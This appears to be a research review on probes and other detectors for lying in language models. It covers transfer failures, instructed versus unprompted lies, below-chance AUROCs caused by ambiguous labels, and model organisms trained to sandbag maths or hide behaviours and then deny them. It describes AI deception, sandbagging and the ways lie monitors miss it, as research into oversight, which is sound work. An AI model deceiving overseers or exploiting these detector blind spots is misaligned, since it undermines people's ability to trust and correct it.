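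That mean looks like chance, but some of the scores behind it were far from 0.5. In all five models, the probe trained on role-playing usually scored deceptive responses in the sandbagging dataset below honest ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. If the two traits were unrelated, the AUROCs would be about 0.5. As with the score of 0.12 on Liars' Bench, some feature must have reversed its link to deception between the datasets. That feature could be format, since the role-playing responses are free conversation and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. It could also be the source of the question, since the benchmark a sandbagging question came from predicts its label on its own with an AUROC of 0.946.

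In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, the result depended heavily on which tokens were used. The role-playing probe had an AUROC of 0.221 on sandbagging when activations were averaged over the whole response, and 0.577 when only the last four tokens were averaged in both training and testing. Replacing every response with one fixed sentence that stated the chosen answer raised the first AUROC to 0.428 and lowered the second to 0.385. Because the AUROC changes by 0.36 with the averaging rule, it is weak evidence of how many traits the model has. The small models were also reading lies written by Llama-3.3-70B rather than producing their own.

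Fine-tuned detectors also transferred badly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that open models told in 12 settings and trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Training on one sort of feigned inability helped the models detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie did.

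### Instructed and unprompted lies

Most training sets contain lies that the model was instructed to tell, while the lies that matter in use are mostly unprompted. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes on DolusChat, a set of 65,000 scenarios, each with a sensitive fact, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. On test replies that the models generated themselves, the probes had an AUROC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

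The probes detected instructed lies much better than unprompted ones. For instructed lies, the chance that the deceptive reply scored above the truthful reply to the same scenario was 0.90 to 1.00, depending on the model and training data. For unprompted lies, it was 0.53 to 0.72. Unprompted lies made up only 9% of the smaller model's deceptive replies and 4% of the larger model's, so they hardly affected the overall AUROC.

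The researchers do not take this as strong evidence that the probes are broken, because the missed lies are subtle. In one scenario, a logistics AI knows that explosives passed through its checkpoint undetected. The reply labelled deceptive admits this in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the probe gave both a lie probability of 0.09. Replies this similar may deserve equal scores, in which case the deceptive label is doubtful.

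Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much better transfer in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using scenarios that gave the model a motive to deceive. Probes trained on unprompted lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed lies reached 0.918 on unprompted ones, compared with 0.981 for probes trained on unprompted lies. The 0.918 is probably slightly too high because it is the best result among several token positions. The directions for instructed and unprompted lying had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. These cosines correspond to angles of roughly 60 degrees, so the directions share a component but are not interchangeable.

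Luikham also tested the shared component by subtracting directions from the activations. Subtracting the direction for instructed fabrication turned 97% of unprompted fabrications into honest answers, and subtracting the direction for unprompted fabrication turned 86%. Subtracting random directions turned 35% on average. The number of scenarios was small, but the differences from the random directions are large.

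Clearer lies seem easier to detect. Glover reports in *Caught and Corrected* that a single difference-of-means direction separated lies that models chose to tell from honest answers to the same scenario. AUROCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 across three Gemma 3 models and Llama-3.3-70B, and from 0.90 to 0.99 on unambiguous cases.

A probe's score also depends on the surrounding conversation. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models about the hidden goals they had been trained to pursue, and the models denied having them. On the denials of one model, which deliberately does badly at maths, a probe's AUROC was 0.626 when the transcript contained only the question, and 0.927 when the previous turn contained a prompt that triggers the hidden behaviour. The AUROC rose for all eight models. The probe and the kind of lie stayed the same, so a gap this large between two datasets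 need not mean that they contain different kinds of deception.

### Eight probes under a role-play test

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the features that earlier probes had picked up in place of lying. They asked three models factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama-3.3-70B, most of the eight earlier probes they tested separated the true answers from the false ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. In that test, however, the prompt gives the answer away, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one does not. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the character prompt.

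Another test compares a correct answer that breaks an instruction with a wrong answer that follows it. The model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe scores both "(13)" and "[11]".

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instruction pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
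| Apollo, role-playing | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney and colleagues | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes in the table gave the obedient wrong answer a higher honesty score than the disobedient correct one. The DolusChat probe performed well on the characters but ranked almost every pair in the obedience test backwards.

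The last row shows a new probe, trained on simple true and false statements and on questions for which the prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt no longer always means telling the truth. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. But it also scored at least 0.900 on the character tests in all three models, even though its training data contained no characters. Better training data fixed a failure that might otherwise have looked like a difference between lying and role-play. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe of Cooney and colleagues scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the character prompt.

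The new probe flags anything that contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant, so it does not distinguish lying from playing a role. von Klinski and colleagues intended this, because a false claim can harm a user whatever the reason for it. For someone who wants to detect intent to mislead, however, the probe lacks discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske point out that whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester wants to measure.

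### One direction or many

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction in a model's activations. Kumar trained probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and the probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data. When Kumar reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, probes limited to one component scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more recovered the signal.

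This result is weaker than it sounds, because a linear probe on five components still adds them up with fixed weights and so also uses a single direction. The experiment shows only that this direction differs from the one along which activations vary most. Glover's single direction worked well on three of the same four models. Kumar's probes provide better evidence against one direction for all deception, because they also failed to transfer between datasets and a poor choice of layer did not explain the failure.

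Kumar's probes also failed when the style of the text changed, but training on several styles brought the mean AUROC back to about 0.98 on styles not in the training data. It may also be possible to make probes generalize across kinds of deception. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that Llama-3.1-8B probes restricted to a small set of principal components detected deception in three new datasets nearly as well as probes trained on those datasets. The components came from the original training activations, so those activations already contained a signal that transfers, mixed with features that don't. Finding that signal without labels from the new dataset is harder. When a language model picked the components by reading the examples that activated them most and least, it closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best available result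 on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

### Correlations that would decide between the readings

Researchers would have to measure at least two kinds of deception by two methods on the same responses to tell several traits from one badly measured trait. None of these studies reports a matrix of such measurements. The table gives rough values one might expect for concealment and overt lies, each measured by its own probe and its own follow-up question.

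| | Probe and question, same kind | Two probes, different kinds | Probe and question, different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several traits, good instruments | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One trait, probes full of shortcuts | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Scores that mostly reflect the method | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Low correlations between two probes, like failures of transfer, could mean either that deception is several traits or that it is one trait the probes read through shortcuts. If deception is several traits, a probe should agree better with a question about the same kind of deception than with a question about another kind. If it is one trait, the probe should agree about equally well with both questions, and better training data should raise all the correlations together. Campbell and Fiske likewise regard comparisons between different methods as the most generally useful evidence. The researchers would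 need to calculate the correlations within responses of similar format, so that differences between datasets do not inflate them.

The existing evidence leans towards a shared signal that most current probes detect poorly. Broader training data and a better choice of components both improved transfer, and neither should help much if the kinds of deception had nothing in common. Hopkins and colleagues also found that Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, could detect lies with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked about them, without training on any particular kind. That may show only that the lies are recognisable from the transcript. There may also be separate signals alongside the shared one, since the directions for instructed and unprompted lies overlap only partly. Hopkins and colleagues have released their data from the 12 settings, and running probes on the open models that produced the data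 would be one way to fill in the matrix.

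## A truth probe that scored below chance: lost information or ambiguous labels?

Probes sometimes do worse than chance on new data. In tests by Natarajan and colleagues, one probe scored 0.374 on lies about well-known facts. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, cites a similar case in which the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalises others. Jayabahu shows that ambiguous training labels can produce a score this low while the truth remains easy to recover. A low truth-probe score on a model trained to deceive therefore does not establish that the model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

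### The ally and the rival

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code given in the prompt, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Jayabahu drew new letters at random for every trial so that a probe could not succeed just by predicting the next letter.

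Some models learned to play through reinforcement learning. A truthful answer to an ally earned 1 point and a false one lost 1, while a false answer to a rival earned 1.5 and a truthful one lost 2. Other models had no such training and instead received a system prompt with instructions to lie to rivals. Of the models trained from four families, only Gemma-2-9B learned to lie to rivals while staying honest with allies under the original rewards and settings. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B learned to do so after Jayabahu changed the training settings or the rewards.

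The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the prompt. Jayabahu fitted some on ally trials only, as a researcher with only examples of honest behaviour would, and others on both ally and rival trials.

### Two labels, one probe

The table lists every combination of speaker and bit, with the correct letter under two possible codes.

| Speaker | True bit | Answer the game calls for | Letter if L = 0, K = 1 | Letter if K = 0, L = 1 |
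|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | L | K |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | K | L |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | K | L |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | L | K |

For allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. A "truth probe" and an "answer probe" fitted on ally trials therefore have identical training data and end up with identical weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More ally trials would not remove the ambiguity, and testing the probe on new ally trials would not reveal it, because the two labels agree there too.

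On rival trials the truth and answer labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to one, whatever the scores. Suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 0.2 and 0.6, and two with a true bit of 0 score 0.5 and 0.9. A trial with bit 1 scores higher than a trial with bit 0 in one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. Swapping the labels reverses every comparison, so the AUROC for the answer is 0.75.

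### What the probes scored

Jayabahu tested both kinds of probe on the same activations, taken from about 150 held-out rival trials per run. These are the AUROCs for the true bit at the final layer.

| Model | Source of its behaviour | False answers to rivals | Fitted on ally trials | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
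| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row is an average over three training runs. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is also an answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994. As with the 0.12 on Liars' Bench, noise alone cannot explain a score so far below 0.5. The activations contain information about the bit, and the probe reads it the wrong way round. (A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because a weak test can also produce it.)

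The information could hardly have been lost in this game, because a model that always tells rivals the opposite of the bit must have some internal state that depends on the bit. A single linear direction, fitted with truth labels for both kinds of speaker, also ranks the rival trials perfectly, with a score of 1.000. That direction cannot simply combine the model's answer with the speaker's role, because the answer would need a positive weight for allies and a negative weight for rivals. It is also not the reverse of the ally-fitted direction, since the cosine between the two was 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer in four reward-trained models, and a reversal would give −1. Jayabahu did not keep the scores on held-out ally trials, so it is not certain that the direction works equally well for allies and rivals.

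The probe fitted on both kinds of trial also had more training data, with 700 examples compared to about 350 for the ally-fitted probe. More ally trials could not have separated the labels, but without a comparison at equal size, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from separating them rather than from the extra data.

A probe fitted on ambiguous labels does not necessarily learn to follow the model's output. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-fitted probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 of 42 and failed only in later layers, closer to the output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar pattern in models trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly for "Alice". Probes fitted only on Alice's prompts could have learned either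 the correct answer or the model's output. On Bob's prompts, probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those in later layers were less predictable.

The last two rows of the table show another complication. When Jayabahu split the Llama model's lie rate of about 50% by the true bit, the rate was 100% for 0 and 0% for 1, because the model told every rival "1". Its ally-fitted probe did not reverse. Perhaps the probe reverses only when a model's actual answers are the opposite of the truth, but Jayabahu could not predict the probe's score from the lie rate or from the model's confidence in its answers.

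### A repeatable score for the wrong property

The three Gemma training runs gave AUROCs of 0.000, 0.010 and 0.006. In a simpler version of the game, where models answered with the digit itself, the AUROC was 0.000 for all 21 reward-trained models. The result is highly repeatable, but the ally-fitted probe fails as a measure of truth on rival trials because it almost always ranks false above true.

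Consistent results across three seeds also made a misleading comparison look convincing. On Llama-3.1-8B in the simpler game, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 for the reward-trained model and 0.985 to 0.998 for the instructed one. The gap suggested that training a model to lie affected its representation of the truth in a way that telling it to lie did not. But the instructed model lied on only 73.5% of rival trials and gave allies the right answer on only 90.2%. When Jayabahu compared eight pairs from other model families in which both models played perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 for both models in every pair.

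### Truth and the model's own judgement

Outside the game, labels rarely coincide completely, but they can coincide often enough to cause the same problem. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) studies probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. The model usually believes its correct answers are correct, so such a probe might be detecting the belief instead. Lu had four models answer questions about maths and film actors, then asked each model whether it believed its answer was right. The informative cases are wrong answers that the model endorsed and correct answers that it rejected.

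Lu computed a difference of means between correct and incorrect answers in one subject, then tested that direction in the other subject on wrong answers the model endorsed and correct answers it rejected. In all eight comparisons, the direction tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Scored as a correctness probe on the same cases, it would have had AUROCs from 0.126 to 0.433, below the chance level of 0.5. Lu selected questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and kept only confident judgements, so the result does not show how often correctness and the model's judgement conflict in ordinary use.

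Adding examples in which the labels disagree may solve the problem only for the kind of disagreement that the researcher thought to include. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe on true and false answers to factual questions in Gemma 3 27B. When the prompt included an "opposite day" announcement and two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The researchers suspected that the probe was detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, so they refitted it with opposite-day examples included.

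The new probe stayed roughly stable on general science questions during later conversations, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. For example, after a role-play in which the model described the power of chakras and called itself a god, the probe scored false answers about chakras as the factual ones. The model's accuracy on those questions had fallen from 77.8% to zero. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the change to the role the model was playing, partly because explicitly fictional stories had a much weaker effect.

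### Measurement invariance

These failures have a common form. The same score means one thing for allies and another for rivals, or one thing early in a conversation and another later. Psychologists call the requirement that it should not do so measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, quotes a formal definition that Meredith published in 1993:

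F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X is the score, ξ the trait, g the group and F the distribution of scores. People with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) gives the example of a depression questionnaire that asks whether someone cries easily. A 19-year-old man who says yes is more likely to be depressed than a six-year-old girl who says yes, so comparing their answers would be misleading.

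Invariance comes in degrees, and *Measurement invariance of the kidney disease and quality of life instrument* lists the usual ones. For a single probe, the relevant quantities are the a and b in a simple model of its score:

score = a + b × trait + error

Metric invariance requires the same b in every group, and scalar invariance also requires the same a. If only a differs, the AUROC within each group is unaffected, but a threshold set on ally trials will misclassify some rival trials. If b differs in size, the probe separates true from false better in one group than in the other. The ally-fitted probe on the reward-trained Gemma model is the most extreme case, because b is positive for allies and negative for rivals.

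### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare prompts, training stages or models by fitting a new probe for each and comparing the AUROCs. Differences in AUROC may then reflect differences between the probes as well as what is being compared. Jayabahu tested how much this matters on the instructed Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals and keeping the model's weights fixed.

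Probes refitted on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs on rival trials ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. Jayabahu also applied the probe fitted for one reference prompt to the other 14 prompts without refitting it. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, so it never reversed.

The refitted and frozen probes differed most under the strictest prompt, which told the model to lie to every rival without exception. On the same trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The low score could easily have been mistaken for evidence that a strong order to lie makes a model suppress the truth. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial for that prompt correctly, so the usual check on held-out data of the same kind as the training data could not have shown which probe to trust. Two of the prompts produced lie rates within 0.2 percentage points of each other, yet their refitted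 probes scored 0.998 and 0.080, so differences in behaviour did not explain the spread either.

A difference between refitted probes can come from the activations, the probes or both. Refitting can also hide a real change, because a new probe may use a different direction and score as well as the old one. Jayabahu found an example in a harder version of the game, described below, in which the model has to work out the bit. In a reward-trained Gemma model, probes refitted on this version reached 1.000 by layer 24, but a direction frozen from the original version fell as low as 0.282.

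A frozen probe has the opposite weakness because it measures only one direction. It can fail when the information is still there in another direction, as in that example, and it can succeed even though the activations have changed in ways it does not register. Across the 14 prompts, the final-layer activations on rival trials differed from those under the reference prompt by an average of 36% of their length, although the frozen probe's AUROC changed little. Brain researchers have a similar problem when they train a decoder under one condition and test it under another. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* reports that success in this test can falsely suggest that the brain represents something the same way under both conditions.

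The frozen probe's results also depend on which prompt it comes from, and Jayabahu tried only one source prompt. The probe's accuracy on ally trials fell to 79.2% for one of the prompts, possibly because its scores shifted relative to its threshold. Reporting both procedures makes the results easier to interpret.

| Refitted probe | Frozen probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | One direction works in both conditions, though other features may have changed |
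| High | Low | The information is present, but the old direction no longer reads it |
| Low | High | The old direction still works, and the refitted probe learned something else |
| Low | Low | The information is missing, or neither probe is good enough to find it |

### A copy of the prompt

In the main experiments the system prompt states the bit, so the probe that scored 1.000 may be reading a copy of the prompt's text rather than anything the model believes. Jayabahu therefore wrote a version in which the model has to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues under a stated rule. On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was reading the result of a computation. But in the run for which Jayabahu reports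 behaviour in detail, this model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and gave allies the right answer on only 73.3%. Three attempts to use rewards to train a model to lie about an inferred bit failed, so the near-zero score has not been reproduced in a model that lies reliably and has to infer the truth.

There is also little evidence that the models use the better probe's direction. Jayabahu added it to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model, at up to 1.35 times their typical length, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. A larger addition did change many answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In the instructed Gemma model, when the true bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction, but only from 37% to 52% with the direction fitted on both kinds of trial. The worse measure of truth therefore had more influence on the answer,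 which would make sense if it tracked the answer. But adding the same direction on every trial may just favour one answer, so the experiment cannot show what either direction represents.

### Published scores below chance

Jayabahu did not reproduce any published below-chance result and does not claim that ambiguous labels caused them. Still, lost information is an unlikely explanation for some of them. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on each of their ten test datasets, and the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports the same pattern for milder failures. A probe trained on other data scored 0.606 on sandbagging, while one trained on the sandbagging responses scored 0.869. However, probes trained on the test dataset can exploit its shortcuts, so these scores show that the labels are recoverable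 but not that the probes detect deception.

Apollo's kind of probe has a different ambiguity, since its training labels record whether the prompt asked for deception. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often that label agrees with whether the model lied, if each instruction accompanies half the trials and only rival trials count:

agreement = ½ × [(1 − lie rate when told to be honest) + lie rate when told to deceive]

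Across five wordings of the instructions, Gemma-2-9B lied in 12.1% of trials under non-deceptive instructions and 85.0% under deceptive ones, so the instruction label matched the model's behavior in 86.5% of trials. Jayabahu trained probes on the instruction label using four wordings, then tested whether they separated lies from truthful answers under the deceptive instruction in the fifth. Only two wordings produced enough of both for a test. The final-layer AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other.

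A researcher with a low published score could test for ambiguous labels by applying the original probe, unchanged, to cases where the candidate labels disagree. Outside a two-answer game, the AUROCs for the two labels need not add up to one, so a high score for the rival label would be evidence of ambiguity. This test requires some deceptive responses with known labels, as does fitting a probe on both kinds of trial. Developers may have no such responses for a model they have not yet caught lying.

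## Lie detectors tested on models with verified beliefs: errors in the labels

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states the secret bit, so anyone can check whether an answer is false. In most other settings, the criterion label, which researchers score a probe against, is harder to establish. A researcher can check a statement about geography against a map, but calling a model's answer a lie also requires evidence of what the model believed, and calling it intentional deception requires evidence of its purpose. Mistakes about the model's belief or purpose change a probe's AUROC even if the probe works perfectly.

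### Role-play and strategic deception

In November 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will conclude, and would stop if the opponent could see the cards. Both the dog and the poker player cause false beliefs, and distinguishing their kinds of deception requires testing how each responds when the audience becomes sceptical.

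Inferring beliefs from behavior is harder with language models than with animals. Observers can usually guess what an animal wants, then infer its beliefs from what it does. They know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two could explain the same answer. A model that only chats also takes few actions that could contradict what it says.

Most deception datasets rely on role-play, which also makes it unclear whether a false statement is a lie or part of a story. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether there was a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that the facility was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But the reply also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as a short story might. Newer and larger models mostly judged MASK's prompts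 much less likely to occur in real use than prompts from actual users. When the researchers told Gemini it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. Gemini may have been writing a character who lies, as a novelist does, rather than lying to the user.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it usually kept to that identity when questioned. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake, not a lie.

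This evidence is circumstantial, since asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may itself raise the doubt. The argument shows only that nobody can yet test whether a probe trained on role-play would catch strategic deception, not that the probe will miss it. A partial solution is to ignore the model's purpose and look only for statements it believes to be false. Both of the large 2026 studies below do this, but they still have to establish what the model believes.

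### Thirteen models with hidden beliefs

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known property. They found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many could have learned to give a certain response to a certain kind of input. Llama-3.3-70B, the basis of many of them, also gives unreliable reports about itself. Without any special training, it produced confessions to each of four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

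The researchers therefore trained 13 new organisms from those two Qwen models, which write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering. The seven hidden behaviours included inventing citations on AI safety, failing maths questions asked in English, and assuming that the user is a woman. For each behaviour, they wrote a prompt describing it, collected responses generated with that prompt, and fine-tuned the model on those responses without the prompt. The resulting models discuss the behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers.

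To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded every response whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief. But fine-tuning had taught the models to write such reasoning, so they might have been reciting it. The researchers therefore also set tasks that depend on the belief without mentioning it. One task was to translate a user's sentence into French, where "I went" is spelled differently for a woman. The gender organisms acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths problems. The paper reports no such test for the other four behaviours, so the labels for seven of the 13 models depend on the chain of thought alone.

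### Where each detector failed

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the transcript, including the chain of thought.
- The Apollo probe averages its scores over the tokens of the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no" when someone asks whether it has just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier uses no activations. It asks 50 yes-or-no questions after the response and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

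The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies the detector flags and the share of honest answers it does not flag. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5.

When prompts told models to answer trivia questions either honestly or falsely, all four detectors did better on more capable models. Across 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlations between detector performance and capability were between 0.41 and 0.71. The judge's trend is partly due to Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which write no chain of thought for it to read and on which it had its lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60.

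On the trained organisms, the judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82. The other three detectors did much worse than on prompted lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

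The Did-You-Lie probe and Apollo's probe have the same median AUROC, but the Did-You-Lie probe has clearly higher balanced accuracy. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, while Apollo's threshold, which was set on ordinary responses, suited these models poorly. Most of the difference in balanced accuracy therefore seems to come from the threshold.

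To find out whether the training or the type of lie caused the decline, the researchers used a prompt to give an unmodified Qwen model the gender behaviour. Apollo's AUROC was 0.68 and the unrelated-questions classifier's was 0.65 to 0.70, so both detect this type of lie poorly even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.90 to 0.93. Cooney and colleagues attribute its lower score on the trained gender models to fine-tuning, but the prompt states the user's gender outright, whereas a fine-tuned model may hold the belief only weakly. The lower score could therefore mean that the probe detects trained lies poorly, or that some of the denials were not lies.

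### Random errors in the labels

The effect of wrong labels on an AUROC is easy to calculate if the errors are random. Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled as lies are really honest, and a share b of those labelled honest are really lies. Suppose also that, among real lies and among real honest answers, the mislabelled cases score like the others. Each pair of a labelled lie and a labelled honest answer then falls into one of three groups:

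- Both labels are right in a share (1 − a)(1 − b) of the pairs, and the labelled lie scores higher with probability A, the true AUROC.
- Both are wrong in a share ab, and the probability is 1 − A.
- One is wrong in the remaining pairs, which compare two lies or two honest answers, so the probability is 0.5.

Adding these up gives

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (A − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

With 10% of each class mislabelled, the factor 1 − a − b is 0.8, and a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.86. Even a perfect detector would score only 0.90. An audit that estimates a and b allows a correction, which involves dividing by 1 − a − b. When the labels are poor, this is as risky as dividing by a low reliability.

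Cooney and colleagues audited one set of labels from Liars' Bench, in which a model counts as lying if it answers a hazardous question correctly under neutral wording and incorrectly when the user mentions building a weapon. An AI checker disputed the answer key for 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If all of these were random label errors, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.74. That probably overstates the effect, because a model is lying when it abandons an answer it believes, even if the answer key is wrong. The checker may also have made mistakes.

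Random label errors probably do not explain all of the decline on the trained organisms. For these errors alone to lower Apollo's AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75, a and b would have to add up to 0.39. That seems too high for lies where the model's reasoning states the hidden belief.

### Cues shared by the label and the detector

Label errors can also raise a score if they depend on something the detector uses. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and writes down its plan to lie for 60 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning flags 57 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40, so it catches 61% of the lies. If the researchers keep only the lies with a written plan, the judge's measured recall is 57 out of 60, or 95%.

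Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their filter favours the judge in this way. A probe could benefit too, if lies that a model has planned in words leave clearer traces in its activations. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers using such labels cannot tell whether a detector picks up deception in general or only deception that the model puts into words. Verifying beliefs some other way would not remove the problem entirely, because researchers need a method that reveals a model's belief to show that it believes the opposite of what it says. Every lie in the test set is therefore one that some method can already detect.

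Labels can also depend on the same superficial cues as a probe. In *Position*, a paper on the need for stronger evidence in research on human-like misalignment, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested Apollo's probes on answers that resembled deception but were meant honestly. In one test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In others, it translates a lie or gives absurd replies in a game called "Wrong Answers Only". The probes often flagged these answers. Whether that is an error depends on the trait the probe is meant to detect. The replies in the game are false and the model presumably knows it, so a detector of known falsehoods could reasonably flag them, but a detector of intent to mislead should not. Neither detector should flag the translation, because the model is not making the claim it translates.

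High agreement between labellers does not rule out such problems, because labellers can make the same mistake. For another benchmark, DeceptionBench, the reported agreement with human labels was 97.1%, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of the scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive.

### Falsehoods that the transcript does not reveal

The FIBS study, which Hollinsworth and colleagues published in October 2026, takes most of its training labels from facts stated in the transcript. If a tool reports that a test failed and the assistant then says it passed, the statement is false whichever model made it. Most transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. Both the first answer and the reply to this question may be honest or deceptive, so the word "yes" does not reveal the label. The researchers estimate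 that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but their standard was another AI model, which may share some of the labellers' mistakes.

They then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader could not identify from the transcript. In one test, they asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times, kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time, and took that answer as its belief. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and collected responses to the same question in which the model did and did not switch. The most flexible probe, a small neural network that reads six layers and many tokens at once, had a nearly perfect AUROC on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. The model's tendency to admit the hint's influence did about as well.

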